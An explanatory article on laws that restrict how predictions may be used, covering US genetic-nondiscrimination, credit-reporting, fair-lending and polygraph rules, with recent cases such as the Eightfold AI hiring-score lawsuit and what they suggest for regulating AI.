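# Laws that restrict the use of predictions: how credit, polygraph and genetic rules fared, and what they suggest for AI

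## What a use restriction is and how to judge one

In the United States, laboratories may develop and sell genetic tests for a raised risk of breast cancer, and anyone may take one, but the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) forbids employers to use the results in hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the act's employment provisions, allows no business justification. According to the EEOC's *Genetic Information Discrimination*, an employer "may never use genetic information" in an employment decision, because the information has no bearing on a person's current ability to work.

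A use restriction leaves a technology legal but forbids certain people to use its predictions for certain decisions. A prediction here means an inference about any fact that nobody has directly observed. The fact may be in the future, such as illness or default on a loan, or in the present, such as a job applicant's honesty or the sex of a fetus. Matsumi and Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, reserve the word for claims about the future. They argue that nobody can show such a claim to be false until the event happens or fails to happen, so a person who loses a job over one has little way to contest it. The broader definition fits existing laws better, since few legislators have distinguished between predictions about the future and the present.

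Governments have restricted the use of credit files, lie detectors, prenatal scans and DNA. Interest in how those laws fared has grown with AI, because machine learning can produce similar inferences from ordinary data.

### Where a law can act

A law can regulate a predictive technology at four points: building it, collecting the data that goes into it, drawing the inference, and acting on the inference.

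Rules on building reach relatively few firms. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that use very large amounts of computation to train a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the act seems to count only the initial training run, so a model that gains its abilities from computation at a later stage might escape. Use restrictions apply instead to whoever uses the tool. But AI bills almost always distinguish the maker of a general-purpose model from the developer who adapts it to a particular job, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) points out that enforcement against individual developers may miss the large firms that steer the technology.

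Rules on collection rest on the idea that nobody can misuse data they do not have. In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions* (2014), the security technologist Bruce Schneier wanted the law to restrict both collection and use. He guessed that companies preferred use rules because they expected to loosen them slowly once they held the data. The law professor Orin Kerr took nearly the opposite view in *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law*, published by Brookings. Kerr was writing about government surveillance, which he divided into collection, processing by machine, disclosure to an official and disclosure to the public. He argued that computers learn most by combining many records that each reveal little, so a strict limit on collection gives up that benefit, and the law should focus on the later stages.

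Kerr's own example gives Schneier some support. In his imagined security program, officials fingerprint every subway rider to catch terrorists. A president then lets the FBI search the records for serious crimes, and soon the searches help solve tax evasion cases. Kerr proposes a clear rule against sharing the data with criminal investigators, but Schneier worries that such rules do not last.

Few laws regulate the inference itself. In an interview quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Problem with Paul Ohm's Suggestion to Regulate Inferences to Protect Privacy* (2011), the law professor Paul Ohm said, "No law I have ever seen regulates inferences." He granted that it seems strange to let someone hold data but forbid them to draw inferences from it. Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) explains that this gap matters because machine learning can extract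 sensitive facts from data that look irrelevant. Privacy law gives people control over their own data, but nobody can tell in advance which data to guard. Bans on revealing fetal sex come closest to an exception. The scan stays legal, but the clinician may not use it to determine or disclose the sex. These bans fit the definition of a use restriction only loosely, because they keep the prediction from the parents instead of forbidding the parents to act on it.

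A pure use restriction applies at the last point, the decision. Legislators tend to add a second restriction at an earlier point. GINA's section on employers, *Employer practices* in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire or to discharge someone "because of genetic information" and generally bars employers from acquiring that information. The EEOC lists six narrow exceptions to the second rule, including one for a manager who overhears talk of a relative's illness. The US ban on lie detectors at work also covers both requesting a test and using its result. A practical reason to restrict both is that a request for a blood sample is easier to prove than an employer's motive.

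### The laws beside their technologies

Legislators wrote these laws at very different moments in the life of the technology.

| Law | The technology at the time | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, US, 1970 | Credit bureaus with files on borrowers; some lenders with scoring formulas of their own | General-purpose credit scores (1989), then machine learning |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act, US, 1988 | A machine already in use for more than sixty years | Software that looks for deceit in a voice or face |
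| Bans on revealing fetal sex, including South Korea, 1987, and India, 1994 | Ultrasound and amniocentesis already in clinics | Tests that read fetal DNA in the mother's blood |
| GINA, US, 2008 | Genetic tests for more than 1,500 conditions; little known use by employers | Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants |

GINA is the clearest case of a law that came before its technology matured. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, recalled that in 2008 the act "seemed like it had come from the future". How early it came depends on whether one counts from its passage or from the first federal bill in 1995, when only about 300 genetic tests existed, most of them for rare diseases and in research settings (Hudson, Holohan and Collins, 2008, *Keeping Pace with the Times*). The science advanced a good deal in the 13 years between, but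 Park, Baruch and Cohen (2026), in *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, describe the genomic medicine of 2008 as "still in its infancy". Individual risk estimates from large population studies came later, and companies now sell polygenic scores for medical traits, as Callier and Prince report in *Legal Uncertainties of Sociogenomic PGS*.

The credit law was only partly early. Lenders had judged borrowers for generations when Congress passed it in 1970 in response to complaints about existing files, but a single credit score that any lender could buy arrived nineteen years later. The polygraph ban came late for the polygraph but early for automated lie detection. The fetal-sex bans also came late, since doctors already had the scanners, and they look early only in relation to newer blood tests. These laws therefore differ in how much they show about whether a legislature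 can regulate a prediction that does not yet work well.

### Why legislators act early, and why others tell them to wait

In *Preempting Discrimination* (2010), the law professor Jessica Roberts calls GINA the first pre-emptive antidiscrimination statute in American history. Congress passed the four main earlier federal laws on job discrimination, which dealt with race and sex (1964), age (1967) and disability (1973 and 1990), in response to a record of exclusion. There was very little such record before GINA, and Roberts finds only three federal cases. In the best known, the railway company Burlington Northern secretly tested workers who complained of carpal tunnel syndrome for a genetic predisposition, and later settled for $2.2 million. One survey of health professionals found 582 people whom employers or insurers had reportedly refused because of a predisposition, a small number compared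 with all the patients those professionals saw.

Opponents called the bill "a remedy in search of a problem". Supporters largely agreed on the facts but saw a rare chance to act before a problem developed.

The drafters' main reason was fear. Congress heard that more than 90 percent of Americans worried that their genetic test results could harm them, and that a third of the women offered a genetic test related to breast cancer had declined it, citing discrimination. This fear kept people out of research studies and away from useful care whether or not any employer was discriminating, so the drafters could try to reduce the fear itself. Louise Slaughter, the New York representative who introduced the 1995 bill, urged Congress to pass a law that would encourage Americans to take the tests. Supporters also argued that genetic discrimination was unfair because people do not choose their genes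 and cannot change them. Critics replied that people do not choose many other health risks either, and GINA does not cover those.

Acting early also let Congress avoid disrupting settled practice, because insurers and employers did not yet have wide access to genetic data. The Congressional Budget Office expected the act to have no significant effect on direct spending. Roberts adds that no recognized group of the genetically disadvantaged existed yet, which gave Congress a chance to forestall a stigma. Congress held back where an industry already depended on the information. It left out the protection some advocates wanted for people who already had a genetic illness. Hudson and colleagues explain that the individual health insurance market of the day set its terms by diagnosed disease, and that such a rule would have severely disrupted it. They also thought it unjust to favor patients whose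 disease was genetic over patients whose disease was not.

The main argument for waiting to legislate is that a problem is hard to define before it arises. Mark Hall of Wake Forest University warned that at that stage "you don't fully know the dimensions of the problem", and a lawyer who testified in 2001 thought a genetic statute could quickly go out of date or even work against its own purpose. Roberts identifies two further drawbacks of legislating early. First, Congress can generally make state governments pay damages for discrimination only where it can point to a pattern of unconstitutional conduct. A law passed before any such pattern exists may therefore leave state employees unable to sue for money. Second, if employers never discriminate on a large scale, nobody can say whether the law prevented it or the danger was never there.

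In 2010 Roberts left that question open, but Areheart and Roberts (2019) present GINA as a success in protecting employees' privacy. They also count lack of awareness and limited scope among the lessons of its first ten years.

### Four tests

"Did it work?" is too blunt a question for laws like these, partly for the reason Roberts gives. We can ask four narrower questions about each law.

Lawsuits are a poor measure of whether a banned use has stopped. Karen Rothenberg, a law school dean, suggested to Congress that the lack of cases might only mean that victims did not know why an employer or insurer had turned them down. Roberts replied that a new right to sue would not help such people. Both points favor rules that help people learn why they were turned down, such as the adverse action notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit.

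The answer also depends on what the law counts as a banned use. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a firm rejects a woman because she carries a cancer mutation. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, as when a height requirement shuts most women out of a job that people of any height can do. GINA allows only disparate treatment claims. Disparate impact may also be weakening elsewhere in employment law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to scrapping guidelines that for decades have helped employers avoid inadvertent discrimination.

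One way to judge a use restriction is to ask whether its text covers later versions of the technology. GINA counts a test as genetic if it detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes, whether the laboratory examines DNA or another material, such as proteins. That definition appears to cover polygenic scores, which start from genotypes, though the technique was barely under way when Congress voted. To an employer, a forecast from one of the newer blood tests for Alzheimer's disease may look much like a polygenic score, but these tests measure proteins that signal the disease process and need not examine anyone's genes, so they may fall outside the definition. In Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), from a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the bioethicist Emily Largent discusses the gaps that US law leaves for people with such results.

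Another test is whether the law achieved its stated purpose. GINA could pass the first test by stopping every employer from using genetic information, and still fail this one if people kept avoiding genetic tests for fear of discrimination. Roberts questioned whether GINA would ease that fear, because it had persisted even though forty-eight states already restricted insurers' use of genetic information by January 2008. She notes that people may not trust the act until a court has applied it, and that a law against a danger can itself persuade the public that the danger is real.

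To judge a use restriction, it helps to know what replaced the banned prediction, because an employer that loses a source of information still has to choose among applicants. The employer may adopt a substitute, which is a different, lawful way to learn the same thing. For example, an employer that can't use a polygraph can give applicants an integrity test, a written questionnaire meant to predict theft and other misconduct. The employer may also use a proxy, which is permitted data that correlates with the banned data and so carries some of the same information. GINA's drafters closed off one obvious proxy by treating family medical history as genetic information. Or the employer may use statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of a group because individual information is missing. A manager who can't see credit reports and believes that young people carry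 more bad debt may pass over young applicants with clean credit records.

Insurance customers adjust too. When insurers are not allowed to ask about a risk or price for it, people who know they are high-risk buy more cover, which is called adverse selection. Premiums then rise, giving low-risk customers a reason to leave. Hudson and colleagues list this among the reasons why the drafters left life, disability and long-term care insurance out of GINA. Federal law therefore forbids an employer to use a woman's positive test for the Huntington's disease mutation against her, but allows a life insurer to turn her down because of it.

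## Case history: credit reporting and lending laws

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) is the oldest law in this group. It limits who may buy information about a person's finances and for what purposes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) limits which facts a lender may weigh when deciding on a loan. Both laws now apply to machine-learning models, though courts and regulators disagree about how far.

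### What the 1970 act requires

Credit bureaus collect records of how people repay their debts and sell them, mostly to lenders. By the 1960s bureaus were expanding across the country and moving from paper files to computers. They sold their reports to lenders, insurers and employers, so the people in the files could not take their business elsewhere. In *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data*, the law professor Chris Hoofnagle writes that before 1970 bureaus collected information on people's sexual orientation, their drinking habits and rumors of encounters with the police. Some investigators made up damaging details.

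Congress protected bureaus that followed the new rules from most defamation suits, and in return they took on duties to the people in their files. These duties apply to a "consumer report", which the act defines in three parts. The seller must be a consumer reporting agency, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to supply reports to others. The information must bear on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, which covers almost anything. Finally, someone must use the information, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose on the act's list.

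Whether information counts as a consumer report depends partly on what it is used for. Suppose a company keeps a list of people who subscribe to a magazine about getting out of debt. If it sells the list to a publisher looking for new readers, the list is probably not a consumer report. If it regularly sells the same names to banks that are deciding on loan applications, the list probably is one, and the company takes on all the duties of a credit bureau.

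Under the FCRA, an agency may supply a report only for a permissible purpose, such as lending, insurance underwriting, hiring or a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer started. Hoofnagle points out that this is a whitelist, because any purpose not listed is unlawful. GINA instead names the forbidden decisions and does not restrict other uses. Employers must also tell an applicant in a separate document that they want a credit report, get written permission, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Several US states bar most employers from using credit reports.

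Agencies must also follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". People can dispute errors in their files, and the agency then has thirty days to investigate and must delete any item it cannot verify. In 1970 people had a right to learn only the "nature and substance" of their files. Congress later extended this right to the full contents, and since 2003 the national bureaus have had to provide a free report every year.

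A lender that turns someone down because of a report must send an adverse action notice naming the agency that supplied it, so the person knows which file to check. The act also gives people a private right of action, letting them sue without waiting for a government agency. A court can award $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation even if the person cannot prove a financial loss.

### How a 1970 definition reached credit scores

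When lenders began buying general-purpose credit scores in 1989, the existing definition of a consumer report already covered them, because a bureau that sells a score is supplying information that bears on creditworthiness, and the lender uses it to decide on credit. The definition applies whether the score comes from a weighted sum or a neural network. GINA's definition of a genetic test, by contrast, depends on what the laboratory detects.

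In 1996 Congress gave people fuller access to their credit files but exempted "risk scores or predictors" from what the bureaus had to disclose. For several years, Americans could therefore read every entry in their files but had no right to see the scores lenders used to decide on their loans. Congress gave people the right to buy their scores in 2003, and in 2010 it required lenders to include the score in rejection notices.

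The definition also covers only businesses that pass information to others, and it excludes a company's account of its own dealings with a customer. A bank that builds its own scoring formula, runs it on its own account records and uses the result itself has not supplied a report to anyone. The exception made sense for a shopkeeper who vouched for a regular customer, but it matters more when a large bank or online platform holds enough data on its own customers to predict their behavior without buying anything from a bureau.

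### How companies worked around the definition

If purpose decides what counts as a consumer report, a company can try to change the purpose, or at least the stated one. Companies have also changed who sells the data and whom it describes.

Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, spun off its insurance information business in 1997 as ChoicePoint. ChoicePoint then bought public records and background check companies, and sold files to insurers, employers and police forces. It treated some products as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and others as outside the act, although both could describe the same people. In December 2004 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained about this to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforced the act. Two months later ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold records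 to identity thieves who posed as small businesses.

The FTC counted more than 163,000 people whose records the thieves obtained. It alleged that ChoicePoint had supplied credit histories to buyers with no permissible purpose, and in January 2006 the company agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million for victims. The settlement did not determine which of ChoicePoint's other products the act covered.

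Because the act protects individual consumers, some sellers instead calculated an average credit score for a household or a handful of neighboring addresses and sold it for marketing. Pam Dixon and Robert Gellman of the World Privacy Forum described this trade in *The Scoring of America* (2014). A lender that buys such scores can aim advertisements for expensive loans at a particular street without ordering a credit report on anyone who lives there.

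A 2011 FTC staff report advised that information that does not identify a specific consumer is not a consumer report, even if a company uses it partly to decide who is eligible. The commission rejected that advice in a 2016 report, *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?*, and now considers a report on particular applicants to be a consumer report even if the seller has removed the names. Neighborhood averages sold for general advertising still appear to fall outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

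The easiest way to try to avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act is to add a disclaimer. Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people from online and offline sources, marketed them to recruiters and background-screening companies. In 2010 it changed its terms to say that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers must not use its profiles for hiring or similar decisions. According to the FTC, it did nothing to stop existing customers from doing so. In 2012 Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the case, the FTC's first about selling internet and social media data for employment screening.

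The case showed that a disclaimer does not protect a company that has been advertising to employers. The case is less useful against a company that has never marketed to employers and pays no attention to how its customers use the data, because the FTC would have to show that the company expected the forbidden use.

Some firms broke the rule. In 2012 Equifax settled an FTC complaint that it had sold data on people with late mortgage payments to a company that resold it. The final buyers marketed products to people in financial distress, and law enforcement had already investigated some of them. Equifax and its customers paid a total of $1.6 million, which is small for companies of that size.

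### The First Amendment

Trans Union, another of the three bureaus, sold marketers the names and addresses of people who, for example, had a car loan or a mortgage. The FTC ordered it to stop because marketing was not a permissible purpose. The dispute lasted about a decade, partly because a federal appeals court first sent the case back for a better explanation of why such lists were consumer reports. The FTC then showed that lenders consider the same facts when they decide on credit. In 2001 the appeals court upheld the order and rejected the company's argument that the Constitution protected the sales as free speech. The court reasoned that the lists concerned purely private matters and so deserved less protection than speech on public issues.

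The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2002. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, and nine years later he wrote the majority opinion in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the leading decision on the constitutional limits of such laws.

*Sorrell* concerned a Vermont law on prescription records. Pharmacies sold data companies records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. The companies turned them into reports that drug makers' salespeople used to tailor their pitches to each doctor. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers could still get them. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011 by six votes to three. It held that Vermont had burdened speech based on its content and speaker, which the state could do only with a strong justification.

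The majority also suggested that Vermont's law might have survived if it had allowed the sale of the records in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as federal medical privacy rules do. The FCRA has much the same form. A law that lists the permitted uses therefore seems more likely to survive than one that leaves data free for almost everyone and forbids one unpopular use. In 2012, a federal court in Pennsylvania upheld the FCRA's limits on reporting old arrests against a background-check company's argument that *Sorrell* had made them unconstitutional.

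Rules about decisions are even safer from free-speech challenges. Refusing someone a loan because of her religion is conduct, and few judges would call it speech. But companies are trying to extend the free-speech argument to AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. xAI argued that requiring AI systems to avoid "differential treatment or impact" compels speech, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The court froze enforcement without deciding the question, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that mainly requires notice and disclosure.

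### Errors in the files and the case against use rules

Congress told the FTC to measure how accurate credit reports are, and the FTC reported the results to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people review nearly 3,000 of their own reports, dispute anything that looked wrong and important, and see what the bureaus changed. The study produced several error rates, which people often confuse.

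| What happened | Share of the 1,001 participants |
|---|---|
| The person disputed at least one potentially important error | 26% |
| A bureau changed a report after the dispute | 21% |
| The person's credit score changed as a result | 13% |
| The new score moved the person into a better risk tier, which could mean a cheaper car loan | 5% |

Hoofnagle reports that 26 percent of participants "had 'material' errors", but that was the share who alleged one. The 21 percent is closer to a confirmed rate, although bureaus sometimes delete an item because they cannot verify it in time, which does not prove it was wrong. Bureaus also refused some valid disputes, so the true rate could be higher. When the FTC later went back to 121 participants with unresolved disputes, about 30 percent accepted that the bureau had been right, and the rest still believed that their reports contained mistakes.

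A 5 percent chance of paying too much for a loan is low for any one borrower, but across roughly 200 million files it would affect about ten million people. Individual errors can also be severe. Hoofnagle describes Judy Thomas, whose file Trans Union kept merging with Judith Upton's. Their Social Security numbers differed by one digit and their first names shared three letters.

Hoofnagle uses this record to argue against regulating big data only through rules on use. He cites a 2013 World Economic Forum report that favored governing "the usage of data rather than the data itself". He argues that American credit reporting tried something close to this for decades and produced "unresponsive and unaccountable bureaucracies". In 2000 the FTC sued all three bureaus for failing to answer the telephone. Experian and Trans Union together had missed more than a million calls. After Congress required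 free reports, Experian steered people from the free site to a similarly named one that sold credit monitoring.

He attributes all this to the bureaus' incentives. People cannot take their files elsewhere or stop a bureau from collecting data about them, and the threat of a defamation suit is mostly gone. Answering a complaint costs a bureau money and brings in none. The bureaus also have little incentive to prevent identity theft, because tighter checks on buyers would reduce sales, and they can sell monitoring to worried consumers.

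Hoofnagle notes that the FCRA's accuracy duty and its duty to delete whatever an agency cannot verify together limited what agencies collected. No bureau can verify rumors about someone's sex life, so the bureaus largely stopped collecting them and concentrated on payment records. The act was therefore never a pure use rule, and one of its clearest successes came from a duty that made some data not worth collecting. This supports his case against pure use rules, since proposals without such a duty would be weaker than the FCRA. But it is also the best reply to him, because it means that the FCRA's failures cannot all count as evidence against use rules.

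Most of the failures Hoofnagle lists involve the duties to answer, investigate and correct. A limit on data collection would not have made Equifax answer the telephone, and the errors in Judy Thomas's file came from careless matching. The sale of mortgage data in 2012 supports his point better, because a bureau directly broke a use rule. He also accepts that credit reporting lets people shop around for loans and can reduce discrimination by directing lenders to financial facts instead of moral judgments.

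Since he wrote, the Supreme Court has weakened the private right of action. TransUnion had offered lenders an alert for customers whose names matched a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, comparing only first and last names. Because of such an alert, a car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez in his own name, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the court held that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had gone to a third party had been harmed concretely enough to sue over the alerts in federal court. The others had the same false alert in their files, but no lender had seen it. Under this ruling, private suits can compensate people after a bad prediction reaches a decision-maker, but they do much less to make an agency fix its files beforehand.

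### Data brokers and AI hiring scores

Regulators have tried to update the FCRA by interpreting the old definition more broadly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, now shares enforcement with the FTC. In December 2024 it proposed a rule for data brokers. A company that sold people's income, credit history, credit score or debt payments would generally have counted as a consumer reporting agency, whatever its customers said they planned to do with the data. The rule would also have covered many sales of the names, addresses and Social Security numbers that bureaus take from credit files.

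The data-broker rule would have treated some information as a consumer report because of its type, so brokers could not have relied on the disclaimer. Smith and Bartholomew (2025), in *Fair Credit Reporting Act Update—2024*, described the CFPB of that period as "activist" and expected more court challenges to its decisions. Under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it reached court, saying it no longer agreed with the interpretation behind it.

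The agency also withdrew its 2024 guidance that the FCRA covers algorithmic scores employers buy to assess workers. That left the question to the courts. Two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, raised it in January 2026 in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*. Eightfold sells software that ranks candidates for large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) lists Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among Eightfold's customers.

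The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers social media profiles, location data and online activity, and uses them to score each applicant from 0 to 5 for likely success. They claim that Eightfold sells consumer reports without taking the required steps, so applicants never see the reports and cannot correct them. They do not have to prove that the scores are biased or even inaccurate. Statutory damages run up to $1,000 per willful violation, so the total could be very large. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* puts Eightfold's database at a billion profiles.

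A score for likely success at work easily fits two parts of the definition, since it bears on personal characteristics and employers use it in hiring. The parties dispute whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use. In a later brief, it denied compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports. Epstein Becker Green says the court may also have to decide whether the exception for a company's own dealings with a consumer applies.

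Eightfold has a helpful precedent, which the judge in its case has to follow. Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, licenses software that lenders use to check whether the company would buy a loan. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states held that this did not make Fannie Mae a consumer reporting agency. The court reasoned that the lender who runs the program, rather than the company that made it, evaluates the borrower.

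The plaintiffs therefore need to show that Eightfold does more than supply a tool, and their complaint seems written to do that. It stresses the data that Eightfold allegedly collects itself. According to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, it also alleges that Eightfold keeps each applicant's data and uses it to evaluate other people for the same job and for unrelated ones. If that is true, Eightfold looks more like a credit bureau with a pool of files than a maker of spreadsheet software. Eightfold's argument is strong if each employer's data stays separate and comes only from that employer's own applicants.

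Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by about the end of that month. A TechTarget contributor argues in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) that a court should not use a decades-old law to settle a matter that belongs to legislators. This objection is less persuasive because Congress defined consumer reports by their purpose rather than by the technology of 1970, and a score that helps an employer reject someone serves one of the purposes it named. Whether Eightfold is the kind of seller the law covers is a harder question, and the text may well favor Eightfold there.

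### What a lender may not use

ECOA controls what a lender does with the information that the FCRA allows it to get. Congress first banned lending discrimination based on sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the CFPB took over in 2011.

Some of its bans target specific predictions. Lenders used to discount a young wife's income because they expected her to have children soon and stop working. Regulation B forbids lenders to use assumptions or aggregate statistics about how likely any group of people is to have children, or to lose income because of it, even if the statistics are accurate. The regulation also bans an early proxy. A lender may consider whether an applicant has a telephone at home but not whether the listing is in the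 applicant's name, because many couples listed their telephone under the husband.

The rule for age is different because it depends on how the lender assesses applicants. A loan officer who relies on judgment generally may not count age against an applicant. A lender with an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as applicants aged 62 or over do not lose points for it. To qualify, the lender must base the system on data comparing creditworthy applicants with others over a reasonable recent period, build and test it by accepted statistical methods, and keep retesting it to make sure that it still predicts. Regulators set these conditions in the 1970s, well before most lenders used predictive models.

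Regulation B also bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion or national origin, with exceptions such as mortgages, where the government wants data to monitor discrimination. This keeps the information from loan officers, but it also means that most lenders cannot check directly whether their models treat groups differently. Many estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Experiments with lending data have found that leaving race or sex out of a model does not remove all information about it.

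### Giving reasons for a model's decision

A lender that rejects an applicant must also give its specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. This duty goes further than the FCRA notice, which mainly identifies the source of the information. Under Regulation B, the lender must name the main factors it actually used, and may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

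With a traditional points system, a lender can identify the main reasons for a rejection by arithmetic, and the regulation's official commentary describes acceptable methods. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed. Suppose those applicants averaged 45 points for length of credit history and 60 for level of debt, and a rejected applicant scored 20 and 50. The gaps are 25 and 10, so the short credit history comes first on the notice.

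A machine-learning model may not assign each input separate points that can be compared. A recent change of address might not hurt most people's scores but might lower the score of someone who also has three new credit cards. Lenders can use methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. A common one, based on Shapley values from game theory, measures how much the score changes when each input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The result also depends on which borrower the lender chooses as a baseline, so two reasonable choices can produce different reasons for the same rejection.

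In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they may not use a model for credit decisions, however complex it is, if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for those decisions. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned them against simply picking the closest reason from the agency's sample checklist. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what the person had been buying, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should describe the behavior that led to the cut.

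The circulars are not legally binding, and the CFPB has withdrawn much of its guidance since 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from ECOA itself and from a part of Regulation B that the agency did not change in 2026. This duty is probably the rule in these two laws that most directly limits which kinds of AI model a lender can use, because it applies whether or not anyone can show discrimination.

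### The end of the effects test

Regulation B used to cover disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, under an "effects test" that dated from 1977. The official commentary gave the example of a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft. Such a rule might exclude women and minority applicants at higher rates, and it would probably be lawful only if income predicted repayment for that kind of credit. Another comment warned that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged on the same grounds. That comment mattered more as lenders moved to machine learning, because a model can learn a proxy for race or sex even if no one at the lender looked for one.

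In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order could not change ECOA, but in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments and on April 22, 2026, adopted the rule as proposed (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The rule, which took effect on July 21, deletes the comment on credit scoring and states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact claims.

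The CFPB argues that ECOA's wording does not support disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under employment and housing laws, relying on phrases about effects, such as a ban on conduct that would "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic and contains no such phrase. However, a Senate report on the 1976 amendments stated that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the employment case that established disparate impact. The Federal Reserve relied on that legislative history in 1977. The CFPB responds that a committee report cannot add what the statute leaves out.

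No appeals court has directly settled the point. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that one court assumed such claims were available without deciding, and that another declined to take a position. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which weakens the 1977 and 2026 interpretations equally.

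Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a banking law blog, reports that fair housing groups sued in Washington in May along with BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that help lenders test their models for bias. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The blog's guess is that the case will reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group filed the other suit in federal court in Boston on October 29.

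Under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral fact as a stand-in for race. If a model relies on the same fact but nobody at the lender intended the result, the CFPB no longer considers that a violation of ECOA. Lenders may keep testing their models for unequal results, but the rule gives them less reason to.

Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages, so a mortgage lender in any state can face a claim over its model's effects. Credit card companies and car lenders can face similar claims under the laws of states such as California, New York and Massachusetts. In other states, an applicant who suspects that a card company's model is unfair would have to sue under ECOA and persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread it.

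## Case history: the ban on lie detectors at work

In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors on job applicants. The evidence for using them in hiring was much weaker than the evidence for credit files, which Congress let lenders keep using under conditions because they help predict default.

### Polygraphs in business before 1988

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No known bodily reaction occurs only when people lie, so examiners compare reactions to different questions. In a burglary case, the examiner may ask about the burglary and then something vaguer that makes most people uncomfortable, such as whether they have ever taken anything that was not theirs. If the suspect reacts more strongly to the burglary question, the examiner treats that as a sign of lying.

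American police adopted the polygraph in the 1920s, and businesses followed. By the 1980s examiners gave more than two million tests a year, according to the figures Congress used. Private businesses accounted for about 90 percent of the tests, and about three-quarters were given to job applicants.

Job applicants were not suspected of a particular crime, so examiners asked them broad questions about past thefts, drug use or lies on the application form. Many confessed to something. A person who believes the machine works may admit to old thefts before the examiner has looked at the chart, and employers valued these admissions whether or not the machine could detect lies.

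The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency that worked for Congress until 1995, reviewed the science in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). It found some evidence that the polygraph could help in criminal investigations but very little research on whether it worked for screening. In ten field studies of criminal cases, examiners on average correctly identified about 86 percent of guilty people but also judged about 19 percent of innocent people to be lying. The results varied widely, and in the worst study examiners judged three-quarters of the innocent people to be lying.

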